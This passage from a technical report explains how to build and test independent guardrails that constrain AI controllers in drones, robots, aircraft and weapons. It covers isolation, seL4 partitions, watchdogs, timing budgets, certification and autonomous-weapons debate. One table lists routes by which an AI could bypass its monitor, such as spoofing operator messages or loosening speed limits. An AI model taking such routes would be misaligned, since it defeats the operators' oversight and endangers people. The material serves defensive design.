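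Opponents of delegation argue that some target selections should never be left to a machine, however well it performs. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states rule out autonomous weapons that target people. One objection is practical. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected under the law of war, and recognising this can depend on a gesture or on what happened a minute earlier. There is also a moral objection, which would remain even if the machines were more accurate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

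A guardrail can help enforce a ban on selecting people, but a rule that blocks any target labelled "person" would fail whenever the AI failed to recognise one. A stronger design requires the operator's consent for every release unless radar measures the target moving faster than, say, 300 metres per second. That threshold rules out anyone on foot or in a lorry but not the crew of a fast jet, so an air-defence system would need further criteria. Limiting autonomous attacks to equipment protects people less than it appears to, because vehicles have crews and fragments may reach bystanders.

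Requiring consent also helps only if the operator has time to judge. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran. If a careful review of each target took 20 minutes, 14 teams would have had to work nonstop for the full 24 hours. A weapon controller could limit the number of consents it accepts from each operator in an hour, or reject one that arrives two seconds after the image. These limits would slow careless approval, but an operator could still wait out the timer and approve an attack on the crane lorry.

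## Keeping the guardrail independent of the AI

A guardrail protects the vehicle only if every command from the AI passes through it and no fault in the AI can disable it. Even a guardrail with correct limits can fail to protect the vehicle if the AI has a second route to the motors, or if a crash in the AI's software brings down the guardrail on the same computer. For aircraft, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, require that no failure of the AI can make the monitor fail. They think isolation can achieve this in principle, but are unsure whether a monitor can detect every failure of an AI. The ASTM standard does not cover integrating hardware and software, so designers have to work out the isolation themselves.

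*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) lists properties of a security monitor that suit a guardrail equally. Nothing can bypass the monitor, it is simple enough for engineers to prove correct, and nothing unauthorised can modify it.

### Tracing every path to the actuators

Engineers should look for ways around the guardrail by starting at the actuators and working backwards. For each motor or valve, they list every wire that can drive it, every device that can send a signal on that wire, and everything that can write to that device, until they reach the AI or run out of connections. Starting from the AI tends to find only the routes the designers intended.

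Take a small survey drone whose AI and flight software share a circuit board. The AI is supposed to send waypoints to the guardrail and nothing else. A search might find these other routes:

| Route from the AI | What the AI could do | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A data bus shared with the motor controllers | Set a motor's speed directly | Connect the motors to the flight software's processor alone |
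| Messages that change flight settings | Raise the speed limit that the guardrail enforces | Refuse these messages on the AI's link |
| The radio | Pass off its own message as the operator's | Verify a signature made with a key that the AI cannot read |
| A graphics processor that writes directly to memory | Overwrite the guardrail's data | Restrict the memory that the graphics processor can reach |
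| Power management | Restart the flight software in mid-air | Take that control away from the AI |

It is easy to overlook that an AI could weaken a guardrail by changing its settings. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used drone autopilot in which an ordinary command can raise the limit on how fast the drone pitches well past a rate that can make it crash.

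The guardrail must also check each command after the last program that can alter it. If the guardrail approves a path and another program then rounds off the corners, the drone may cross a geofence that the approved path did not cross. The guardrail should also be the component that sends the command. If it only returned an approval, the AI could get approval for one command and send a different one.

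Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a rover whose neural network has no access to the motors. The network writes a proposed speed and turn to a buffer, and separate safety software checks the proposal and drives the motors. Near an obstacle, the safety software caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the caps took effect in the bends and the rover still finished its course. The attacker could change only a multiplier, so the experiment tested the speed caps more than the network's isolation from the motors.

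### Partitions on a shared computer

Partitioning lets the AI and the guardrail share one computer without interfering with each other. Memory partitioning gives each its own region of memory and uses hardware to block access to the other's. This stops a bug in the AI software from corrupting the guardrail's limits.

Time partitioning stops the AI from taking all the processor's time. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. A network driver limited to 2 microseconds in every 10 can interrupt the loop often, but it takes at most 20% of the time, so the loop still meets its deadline. An AI program stuck in an endless calculation would use up its share and then wait. It could still slow the guardrail by filling the cache or the memory bus, which both programs use. To prevent this, the software that separates the rover's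 two sides can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth.

Whatever enforces the partitions has to be more trustworthy than the programs inside them. A separation kernel is an operating system core that does little more than enforce partitions. seL4, the best-known formally verified kernel for this purpose, has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4's code matches its specification and that it enforces the access rights the designer assigns.

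Boeing tested the approach on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, hackers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had compromised the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it. Boeing's engineers then moved the mission software onto seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the security benefit came from splitting the software into partitions joined by narrow channels, and that running all of it in a single virtual machine added no security.

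For a flight in February 2017, the attackers were given full control of the partition that ran the camera. At worst, they could send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. The helicopter flew its course safely. DARPA says it was confident enough to put two test pilots aboard during the attack.

The proofs have gaps that matter for AI. Heiser reports that the version with processor-time limits will remain unverified until about 2027, and that the proofs cover only a single processor core. AI software usually needs several. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its drone autonomy software on seL4. Two applications did not fit on the one available core, so they ran in a simulator instead. The drones in that test were also simulated.

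A correct kernel will also enforce a wrong configuration. If the designer gives the AI's partition access to the motor bus, the proof of the kernel offers no protection. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

### Separate processors and lockstep cores

Until those gaps close, a guardrail on a high-risk vehicle is safer on a separate processor, which keeps running if the AI crashes or saturates its own memory. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, show this layout on a 52-kilogram NASA research drone, where the guardrail has its own processor and the autopilot is a separate unit. The extra hardware adds weight and uses more power, which is why Nesti and colleagues kept the AI and the guardrail on one chip. A separate processor also doesn't stop a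 bad command that arrives over the proper link, so the monitor still has to check every command.

Lockstep cores detect faults in the guardrail's own processor. Two cores run the same instructions at the same time, and a circuit compares their results. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the circuit raises an alarm. With only two cores, the circuit can't identify the correct result, so the system needs a restart or a second pair. Lockstep does not detect programming errors, because both cores calculate the same wrong answer.

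NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter combined several of these measures. A phone processor handled visual navigation, data and telemetry, according to Aerospace America. *A drone on Mars hints at space computing things to come* (Kwan, 2021) describes two high-reliability processors that ran the real-time flight control in lockstep. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* adds that a radiation-tolerant programmable chip passed data between the computers and controlled the actuators. A designer could put an AI in the phone processor's place without connecting it directly to the rotors.

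### Watchdogs, programmable logic and physical stops

A watchdog timer is a hardware countdown that software has to restart regularly. If the AI's software hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware switches to the backup. The watchdog does not detect wrong commands that the AI sends on time.

The guardrail needs a watchdog as well, and it should restart the countdown only after completing a check. If a background routine restarted the countdown instead, it might keep doing so after the monitor had frozen. When the guardrail's own watchdog expires, something else has to respond, such as a simple landing controller.

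A programmable-logic monitor runs the check on a chip whose circuits engineers configure for that one task. At 100 million clock cycles a second, a comparison that takes 20 cycles finishes in 0.2 microseconds, whatever the processors are doing. The monitor can keep a motor command within its range even if all the vehicle's software has crashed. The AI must not be able to reload the chip's configuration.

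The patent *System and apparatus for assured Limitation of flight operations* describes an electrical interlock for drones, a device that cuts power unless certain conditions hold. Four modules monitor the communications link, the operator's termination command, and the time left before the drone reaches its horizontal and vertical boundaries. Unless all four output "SAFE", a relay can disconnect the motors from their power source.

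This stops the drone whatever its software commands, but a drone with rotors then falls. In a flight test that NASA describes, a guardrail called Safeguard shut down a drone heading for its objective, and the drone dropped into a safety net, damaged but potentially repairable. A false intervention can therefore damage a drone that was flying safely. If each of the patent's four modules wrongly withheld its "SAFE" signal on one flight in 1,000, about one flight in 250 would end in a fall.

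A hard actuator stop is a physical barrier to movement, such as a block that keeps a steering arm from turning beyond 10 degrees. No command can override it, even in an emergency that requires a sharper turn. A block that prevents a warehouse robot from swerving dangerously at speed would also keep it from turning into a narrow aisle.

### Authenticated commands

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone with a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way. Adding a message number lets the receiver detect a replayed command. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) also lists checksums among the ways to protect data in a vehicle. A checksum detects accidental corruption, but a forger can calculate one that matches a fake message.

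An authenticated command can still be unsafe. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a drone that accepts a genuine command to open its parachute while it is still climbing. A disgruntled employee with a valid key could send that command. A monitor that first checks the drone's altitude and climb rate would block it, but an attacker who had taken over the onboard network software might be able to route the command around the monitor. Amorim and colleagues therefore put the network software in one seL4 partition and the monitor and flight software in another, and tested this design on simulated drones.

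### Enforcing limits in software or hardware

| Method | Speed | Flexibility | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Microseconds to milliseconds, varying with load | Can use maps, predictions and changing limits | Hardest, because the operating system and timing need evidence too |
| Programmable logic | Often under a microsecond, with fixed timing | Suits simple comparisons and timers | Easier for a small check |
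| Relay or interlock | Milliseconds | On or off | Easy, since four inputs have only 16 combinations to test |
| Mechanical stop | Immediate at the limit | One fixed limit | Engineers can measure it |

Software suits a geofence because the check needs a map and a stopping-distance calculation. A maximum motor speed needs only one comparison, so programmable logic can enforce it, even if the software has failed. Small pieces of software are easier to verify, so Hook and Skoog use several simple monitors, for hazards such as terrain and airspace boundaries, instead of one that covers everything.

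### A timing budget

The warehouse robot's stopping distance allowed 0.25 seconds before the brakes acted. If somebody pushes a trolley into its path, that time has to cover everything from the sensor reading to the brakes. An illustrative budget might be:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next lidar scan | 100 ms |
| Convert the scan into distances | 20 ms |
| Wait for the guardrail's next check | 20 ms |
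| Check the distances and select a stop | 5 ms |
| Send the stop command to the brakes | 5 ms |
| Bring the brakes to full force | 80 ms |
| Reserve | 20 ms |
| Total | 250 ms |

The budget has to use the longest times. The average wait for the next scan or the next check is half the longest wait, so using average waits would put the stages before the reserve at 170 milliseconds instead of 230.

The table leaves out the AI's response time because the guardrail doesn't wait for the AI. If the guardrail ran a check only when the AI sent a new command, and the AI took 150 milliseconds to respond to each scan, the delay would grow to 380 milliseconds even without the reserve. At 1 metre per second, the robot would then need 0.89 metres of clear floor, including its margin, but could rely on only 0.8 metres.

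The AI still needs a deadline for its commands, say 100 milliseconds after each scan. If its command for scan 41 takes 130 milliseconds, scan 42 has already arrived and the guardrail discards the command. An old command might pass the physical check and still be wrong, for example by turning the robot into an aisle it has just passed. The robot instead continues with the last accepted command if that command is still safe according to scan 42. After two late commands in a row, the guardrail stops the robot. Each command must carry the number of the scan it is based on, because otherwise the late command for scan 41 would look like a quick command for scan 42.

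Occasional late answers from an AI model are normal. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues note in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that AI computations may come at irregular times, need special processors and cause noticeable delays. Nesti and colleagues measured these delays on a motorised pendulum that a small neural network kept upright. The control software ran every 4 milliseconds, and the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The safety calculation took less than 4 microseconds.

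The longest of 10,000 round trips therefore finished only 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. At one trip every 4 milliseconds, 10,000 trips take only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well include a late one. The pendulum's monitor checks every 2 milliseconds whether the network has supplied a new output, and can switch to a conventional controller if it hasn't.

### What two protections can share

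Suppose a drone has two protections against leaving its area: a software geofence and a separate unit that cuts the motors. Each fails once in every 100 times the drone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail once in every 10,000 times.

Now suppose that, as with the missile's two arming switches, some failures disable both protections at once, here a tenth of each one's total. With p for the failure rate of each protection and β for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

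P = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 times in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for 10 of these. A third protection exposed to the same cause would bring the figure down only from 10.8 to 10.0, while cutting the shared fraction to 1% would bring it down to about 2. Engineers can seldom measure β directly, because double failures are rare, so they have to look for the things that the protections share.

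#### Sensors

Dill, Young and Hayhurst designed Safeguard to work independently of the drone's autopilot, and DroneBelow reports that Safeguard has its own GPS receiver. A second receiver helps if the first one breaks, but a jammer can block both. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail for the same reason.

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) used GPS, inertial and camera-based monitors to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line while a neural network guided the steering. The monitors are not fully independent of one another, because the camera-based estimate resets the GPS one and the inertial estimate starts from whichever of the other two is better. An error in one can therefore spread to the others.

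Nesti and colleagues' rover has a similar weakness. Its monitor relies on lidar because camera distance estimates are less dependable, but the neural network steers using the same lidar. If the lidar missed a glass door, the network would drive the rover towards it and the monitor would not stop the rover.

Fenn and colleagues cite the objection that a monitor with a separate sensor will usually perceive less well than the AI. If the two share a sensor, the monitor should receive the raw readings. Otherwise a fault in the AI's processing could corrupt the monitor's input, or engineers would have to verify that processing to the monitor's higher standard.

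#### Power, data and design

A graphics processor can draw a surge of current when the AI starts a large calculation. If the guardrail uses the same power supply, the voltage may drop far enough to restart both the processor and the guardrail. A separate regulator and a small battery for the guardrail would prevent this.

A guardrail on separate hardware can still fail along with the planner if both use the same data. If their shared terrain map lacks a new radio mast, the planner may route the drone into the mast and the guardrail will approve the route. Bad sensor data can have the same effect, and has caused fatal crashes of aircraft whose software worked as designed. Hook and Skoog's guardrail checks whether its measurements are consistent with each other and with how the aircraft can move, and it has a second switch for when the data become unreliable.

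Two programs can also share a design error if they use the same software library or the same mistaken requirement. Having separate teams write them makes shared coding mistakes less likely, but both teams will convert feet to metres wrongly if the specification gives the wrong factor.

An aircraft designer may be able to develop the AI to a lower standard because a guardrail supervises it, but Fenn and colleagues point out that the designer can take this certification credit only once. If the guardrail has already justified a lower standard for the whole system, it can't justify another reduction for the AI inside it.

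### Who may change or override the guardrail

A guardrail that nobody could change would soon be wrong, since payloads, airspace and missions change. But every way of changing it is also a way of disabling it. For the survey drone, the permissions might be:

| Change | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit | Operator, including in flight | The drone must still be able to comply |
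| Loosen a limit within the engineers' maximum | Operator and a second person | Both sign, and the change expires |
| Raise the engineers' maximum | Design engineers | On the ground, after a new analysis |
| Override one intervention | Operator | One limit, for a fixed time |
| Update the guardrail's software | Design engineers | On the ground, signed, after repeating the tests |

The AI appears nowhere in the table, though it can tell the operator that a limit is preventing the mission.

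Even tightening a limit needs a check. If the operator moves the geofence to within 50 metres of a drone that needs 102 metres to stop, the guardrail should slow the drone before the new boundary takes effect, or report that it can't comply.

American aviation rules give final authority to the pilot in command, who may break a flight rule in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether this still makes sense when the pilot is on the ground and cannot intervene in the AI's decisions in time. A guardrail override that the operator can use quickly preserves that authority. Each override should apply to only one limit, so that an operator who lets the drone cross a geofence to avoid a rescue helicopter doesn't also turn off its minimum altitude. It should also expire, because an operator dealing with an emergency may forget to restore the limit.

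Developers should release updates to the AI and the guardrail separately. ASTM revised its standard partly so that developers could upgrade an AI after certification with few changes to the approval. That works only if the guardrail stays the same. If one package updated both, each routine improvement to the AI could alter the guardrail, and engineers would have to verify it again. Before take-off, the drone can check that the guardrail's software and limits match a signed record of the approved version, and stay on the ground if they don't.

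The log should record each change and override, with the old and new values, the time, the reason and the people who signed. It should be kept on a recorder that neither the AI nor the operator can edit, with a copy sent to the ground when the link allows. If each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, an investigator can detect a missing entry. The log should also record rejected attempts, because an AI that repeatedly sends setting changes over a link meant for waypoints may have a fault that is not yet visible in its flying.

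## Testing a guardrail before relying on it

Engineers test a guardrail in stages, from a proof about a simplified model to trials of the real vehicle. Each stage adds part of the real system, such as the flight computer or the motors, so a new fault probably comes from whatever they just added. The early stages are also cheap enough to repeat after every change.

In their spacecraft framework, Hobbs and colleagues call for set criteria for moving from one stage to the next. For a guardrail, reasonable criteria might be:

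| Stage | The guardrail passes if | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the switching logic | The vehicle stays safe in every possible run of the model | Anything the model leaves out, such as wind, and errors in the code |
| Simulation | It intervenes in time in every attempt to break a limit, with few false interventions | Failures that no test case reached, and physics missing from the simulator |
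| Flight processor in the loop | It gives the same results on the vehicle's own computer, and every check meets its deadline | Sensor noise and the real response of the actuators |
| Hardware in the loop | It still intervenes in time with real components and deliberate faults | The forces of real motion, because the vehicle stays on the bench |
| Flight or sea trials | The vehicle stays within each limit while testers try to break it | Rare conditions and rare failures, because trials are few |

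Suppose the survey drone's guardrail allows 102 metres for stopping from 30 metres per second. The proof and the simulation both use a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the guardrail passes both. On the flight processor, the check competes with other software and the delay rises to 0.5 seconds, which adds 3 metres. The engineers then find on a test stand that the motors can brake the drone at only 4.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is therefore 115 metres, and the engineers can correct the limit before the drone flies.

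### NASA's proof of the Simplex scheme

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) proves the Simplex scheme safe using PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

The NASA team modelled the vehicle as a program that repeats one choice. If the monitor's condition holds, the learned controller flies until the next check, at most τ seconds later. If the condition fails, the backup flies. The team proved that the vehicle meets its safety requirement in every possible run of this program, provided that:

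- At the start, the vehicle is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup could keep the vehicle safe from there.
- From any safe state, the vehicle stays safe until the next check whatever the learned controller does. If the monitor's condition then fails, the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.
- Once the backup takes over from such a state, the vehicle stays safe however long the backup flies.

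Engineers with a new vehicle can reuse the general proof once they establish these conditions for their own monitor and backup. If the backup may hand control back, they must also show that the monitor's condition holds whenever it does so. A separate theorem establishes only that the backup restores this condition in at least one possible run, so the backup might keep control indefinitely in others.

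The proof treats the learned controller as a black box, but it requires a bound on how far the controller can move the vehicle between checks. In all three of the paper's drone examples, that bound comes from a maximum speed. Something other than the learned controller, such as the motors' power or a conventional speed limiter, has to guarantee that maximum.

In one example, a learned controller flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular zone. If the aircraft leaves the zone, the backup turns it until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. The ring of airspace around the zone has to be wide enough to contain the turn:

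w = Vτ + 2V/ω

where V is the maximum speed, τ the longest time between checks and ω the turn rate in radians per second. An aircraft with a maximum speed of 28 metres per second, a check every half second and a turn rate of 0.25 needs a ring 238 metres wide. The zone itself must also be large, with a radius of roughly 320 metres in this case. In a smaller one, the centre could lie inside the aircraft's turning circle, and the aircraft would circle without ever facing it.

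The model leaves out wind. At worst, the backup's turn takes the aircraft outwards for half a circle, which lasts 12.6 seconds. A wind of 5 metres per second could push the aircraft another 63 metres in that time, so an aircraft that met the proof's conditions could still leave its airspace. The example also ignores height and gives the monitor the aircraft's exact position. For a real aircraft, engineers would have to show that the position error fits within the margin, that the checks happen every half second, and that the backup achieves the turn rate in the model. Slagel and colleagues leave the difficulties of deploying the scheme in an industrial system to others.

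Even so, trying to prove a design safe can uncover requirements that its designers overlooked. In an example where one drone follows another, the team discovered through the proof that they needed an upper limit on the time between checks.

Engineers also have to show that the software on the vehicle matches the monitor they proved safe. NASA writes some monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant), and a compiler translates them into code the vehicle can run. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that compares the compiler's output with the original specification. Checking each translation takes less work than proving that the compiler is always correct. The check would not reveal an error in the specification itself, such as a minimum height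 in feet that should have been in metres.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simple simulators leave out much of the physics and can run thousands of cases quickly. Detailed ones are slower but can show, for example, what happens when an actuator reaches its limit. With either kind, most randomly chosen cases reveal little about a guardrail. If each test starts the drone at a random point in the last kilometre before the fence, flying towards it at 30 metres per second, only one start in 100 is within 5 metres of the 102-metre threshold, where a small error would change the guardrail's response.

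*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a tool that concentrates on this boundary. It builds a statistical model of where the system is safe, then chooses the next test that should improve the model most. They used it on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway's centre line, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images.

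When two versions of the network were tested alone, one had a small bias on one side of the line and the other made large errors on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily once they were connected to the steering controller, which could tolerate the errors. Testing only the networks might have led engineers to reject a usable one. A controller can also amplify errors that looked harmless, so engineers need to test the whole loop.

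Adaptive stress testing trains a second AI to find disturbances, such as gusts, that make the system fail. Baheri, Ren and colleagues warn in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) that this method can miss isolated failures and tends to find variations on those it has already found. They propose using a fast simulator to guide the search in a detailed one, but their early results came from a simple grid world rather than an aircraft.

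### From simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues first tested the Sun-avoiding satellite's neural network in thousands of simulations with textbook physics, then in others with a more detailed model of the satellite. Next, they ran ten tests with the network on the spacecraft processor while a separate computer simulated the satellite's motion. In eight hardware tests, the commands also passed through a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove reaction wheels.

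In each of these tests, the simulator calculated how the satellite would respond to the network's command and sent back the new state. Traditional processor tests often use recorded data instead. They can show that the software runs on time, but the network's commands do not affect its next input, so a series of bad commands cannot build up into a failure.

The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the calculation of its waypoint commands contained an error. The team corrected both problems on the ground.

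In orbit, the network kept the sensor more than 45 degrees from the Sun. The simulations usually reproduced the satellite's orientation to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences while it settled after a big turn. These comparisons show that the simulators were accurate, but they were not forecasts, because the team ran them after the flight using the satellite's actual starting state. The hardware tests included no deliberate faults, so the study provides no evidence about how the network would perform if a sensor or wheel failed.

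#### The performance watchdog

Hobbs and colleagues also tested software that predicts whether the network will keep meeting its requirements. They call it an AI watchdog, but it differs from the hardware timer that detects frozen software. They used simulation data to fit a statistical model to the network's internal signals. The model estimates the chance that the satellite will keep the sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

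When the model was applied to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, when it turned away from its target to avoid the Sun. An operator watching the prediction would have had almost six minutes' notice.

This result is promising, but it comes from one gradual event. The Sun's path is predictable, so a conventional calculation could also have warned that the Sun was approaching the target. The study doesn't report the watchdog's false alarm rate or its alarm threshold, on which the length of the warning depends. The watchdog also predicted a missed target rather than a danger, since turning away was the correct action for the satellite.

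The flight is much weaker evidence about the guardrail. Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of the guardrail's performance to later work. Their results show that the network avoided the Sun, but not that the guardrail would have stopped it from pointing at the Sun.

### Trying to break the limits

A good AI rarely triggers its guardrail, so testers have to supply the bad commands. On VISTA, a pilot did this by pushing against the limits. For an uncrewed vehicle, a test program can take the AI's place. It might command full speed towards the fence, reverse its command at every check, or send nothing.

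Testers can also disable or degrade parts of the vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* tested its Simplex design first with equations, then in a detailed simulator that included effects the equations left out, and finally on a physical robot. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when the robot's controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples.

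The first trials should use limits with no real hazard behind them. A drone team can put the fence 300 metres inside the true boundary, and an undersea team can protect an imaginary cable on an empty stretch of seabed. If the guardrail fails, the testers can measure the overshoot without losing the vehicle. They should also record the remaining margin in successful trials. Ten stops with 1 metre to spare would all count as passes, but a slightly stronger tailwind could cause a failure.

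### How much a run of successes proves

If a guardrail succeeds in all of n independent trials, it could still have a failure rate as high as p, at 95% confidence, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For the 14 successes on VISTA, p is 19%, meaning that a guardrail that failed 19% of the time would still pass 14 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts. For larger numbers of trials, n, p is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them |
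|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. At VISTA's pace of 14 test points in five flights, 3,000 trials would need more than 1,000 flights. The taxiing simulation by He and Schumann takes about three minutes a run, so one computer could finish 3,000 runs in 150 hours. But if the simulator used the wrong braking figure, all 3,000 runs would contain the same error.

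The formula applies only to independent trials that represent the conditions in service. Singletary and colleagues flew one jet over less than two weeks, so their trials had much in common and are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones. Tests aimed at the boundary are the best way to find faults, but they don't represent normal service, so the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate there. A programme needs both random and targeted tests, and should report them separately.

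Only trials in which the guardrail had to act can show how often it misses an unsafe command. A thousand hours in which the AI proposed nothing unsafe would provide no evidence of this. How often the vehicle breaks a limit also depends on how often the AI proposes unsafe commands. If the guardrail misses one unsafe command in 1,000 and the AI proposes one every 10 hours, the vehicle breaks a limit about once in 10,000 hours. If a retrained AI proposes one every hour, the vehicle breaks a limit about once in 1,000 hours, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

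This complicates one of the main attractions of guardrails, that developers should be able to replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, contends that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which this works, and that a common certification pattern violates them. A proof that covers every possible command still holds for a new AI, but a measured failure rate may not, because the new AI may make different mistakes from those in the tests.

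False interventions add up quickly because the guardrail checks so often. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-intervention rate of 0.1% per check would produce 36 false interventions an hour, far more than pilots would tolerate from Auto GCAS. An operator who would accept one false intervention in 100 hours needs a rate below one in 3.6 million checks, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300 hours of flying without a false intervention.

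Successive checks are not independent. A two-second sensor fault could produce 20 false alarms in a row, but the operator would experience them as one intervention. Testers should therefore count interventions per flight hour as well as false alarms per check.

### How authorities treat a guarded AI component

Civil aviation has established rules for a guardrail's software but is still writing rules for the AI. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, applies only to conventional software. A monitor is usually conventional software, so developers can certify it separately from the AI. They can also use mathematical proofs as evidence under a companion document, DO-333, which covers formal methods.

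The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the satellite's network, is due in June 2027.

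#### Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by the role left to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An AI that flew an uncrewed aircraft by itself would be Level 3.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Guidance for Level 3 and for reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage, in a proposed concept paper on which EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

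Under EASA's 2021 guidance, which He and Schumann applied to their taxiing aircraft, the applicant collects evidence about the AI's data, training and performance, then determines whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the applicant has to add "safety risk mitigation", which could be a runtime monitor with a fallback. Such a guardrail can compensate for a gap in the evidence about the AI, but the applicant must still meet the other objectives. The guidance therefore gives the guardrail less credit than the ASTM scheme does.

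#### The United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not settled the question either. An FAA (2024) briefing on its AI safety roadmap lists runtime assurance as supporting research. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA also aims to use existing regulations as far as possible. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance.

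Another approach is to organise the evidence as an argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries this on an AI function at level A, the most critical category of airborne software. It uses the Overarching Properties method, which requires evidence of intent, correctness and innocuity. For a guardrail, intent means that the limits are the ones the operation needs, and correctness means that the software enforces them. Innocuity means that nothing else the guardrail does causes unacceptable harm, so a false intervention that made an aircraft pull up into another would violate this property.

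American military aircraft have to meet the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, which assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. Rowanhill and colleagues examined two of its sections and identified two criteria that a complex neural network could not practically meet through direct verification. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and the guardrail can satisfy it only for the hazards that its limits cover. The researchers found no such restriction for criterion 15.2.3, which requires a plan to verify every function.

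The argument by Rowanhill and colleagues requires 51 pieces of evidence. Eleven are proofs, equations and mathematical analysis, which form the largest group. Five are simulation results, and only one comes under performance analysis and testing. The argument is a proposal, and regulators would have to judge whether it is strong enough. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse the handbook's sections on systems and control behaviour, so other criteria could raise further problems.

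### Evidence for a reviewer to demand

A reviewer who has to approve a guardrail should ask for:

- A list of hazards, with the limit that covers each one and a clear note of those that no limit covers.
- Every assumption in the proof as a number, such as maximum speed or turn rate, with a measurement showing that the real vehicle meets it.
- Evidence that the code on the vehicle matches the specification.
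- The longest measured time from sensor reading to actuator response, on the flight processor, with the AI running at full load.
- The number of times the guardrail had to act, the missed interventions, and the false interventions per hour, with upper bounds and separate figures for random and targeted tests.
- Results with a frozen sensor, a weakened actuator, late commands and no commands.
- Recordings of deliberate attempts to break each limit on the real vehicle, including the size of any overshoot.
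- The exact versions of the AI, the guardrail and the limits in each test, and a rule for which tests to repeat when any of them changes.

The assumptions behind the proof deserve the most time. Engineers often build the simulator from the same assumed figures, so a wrong figure can invalidate the proof even though thousands of simulations succeed.

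## How guardrails fail, and what they cannot catch

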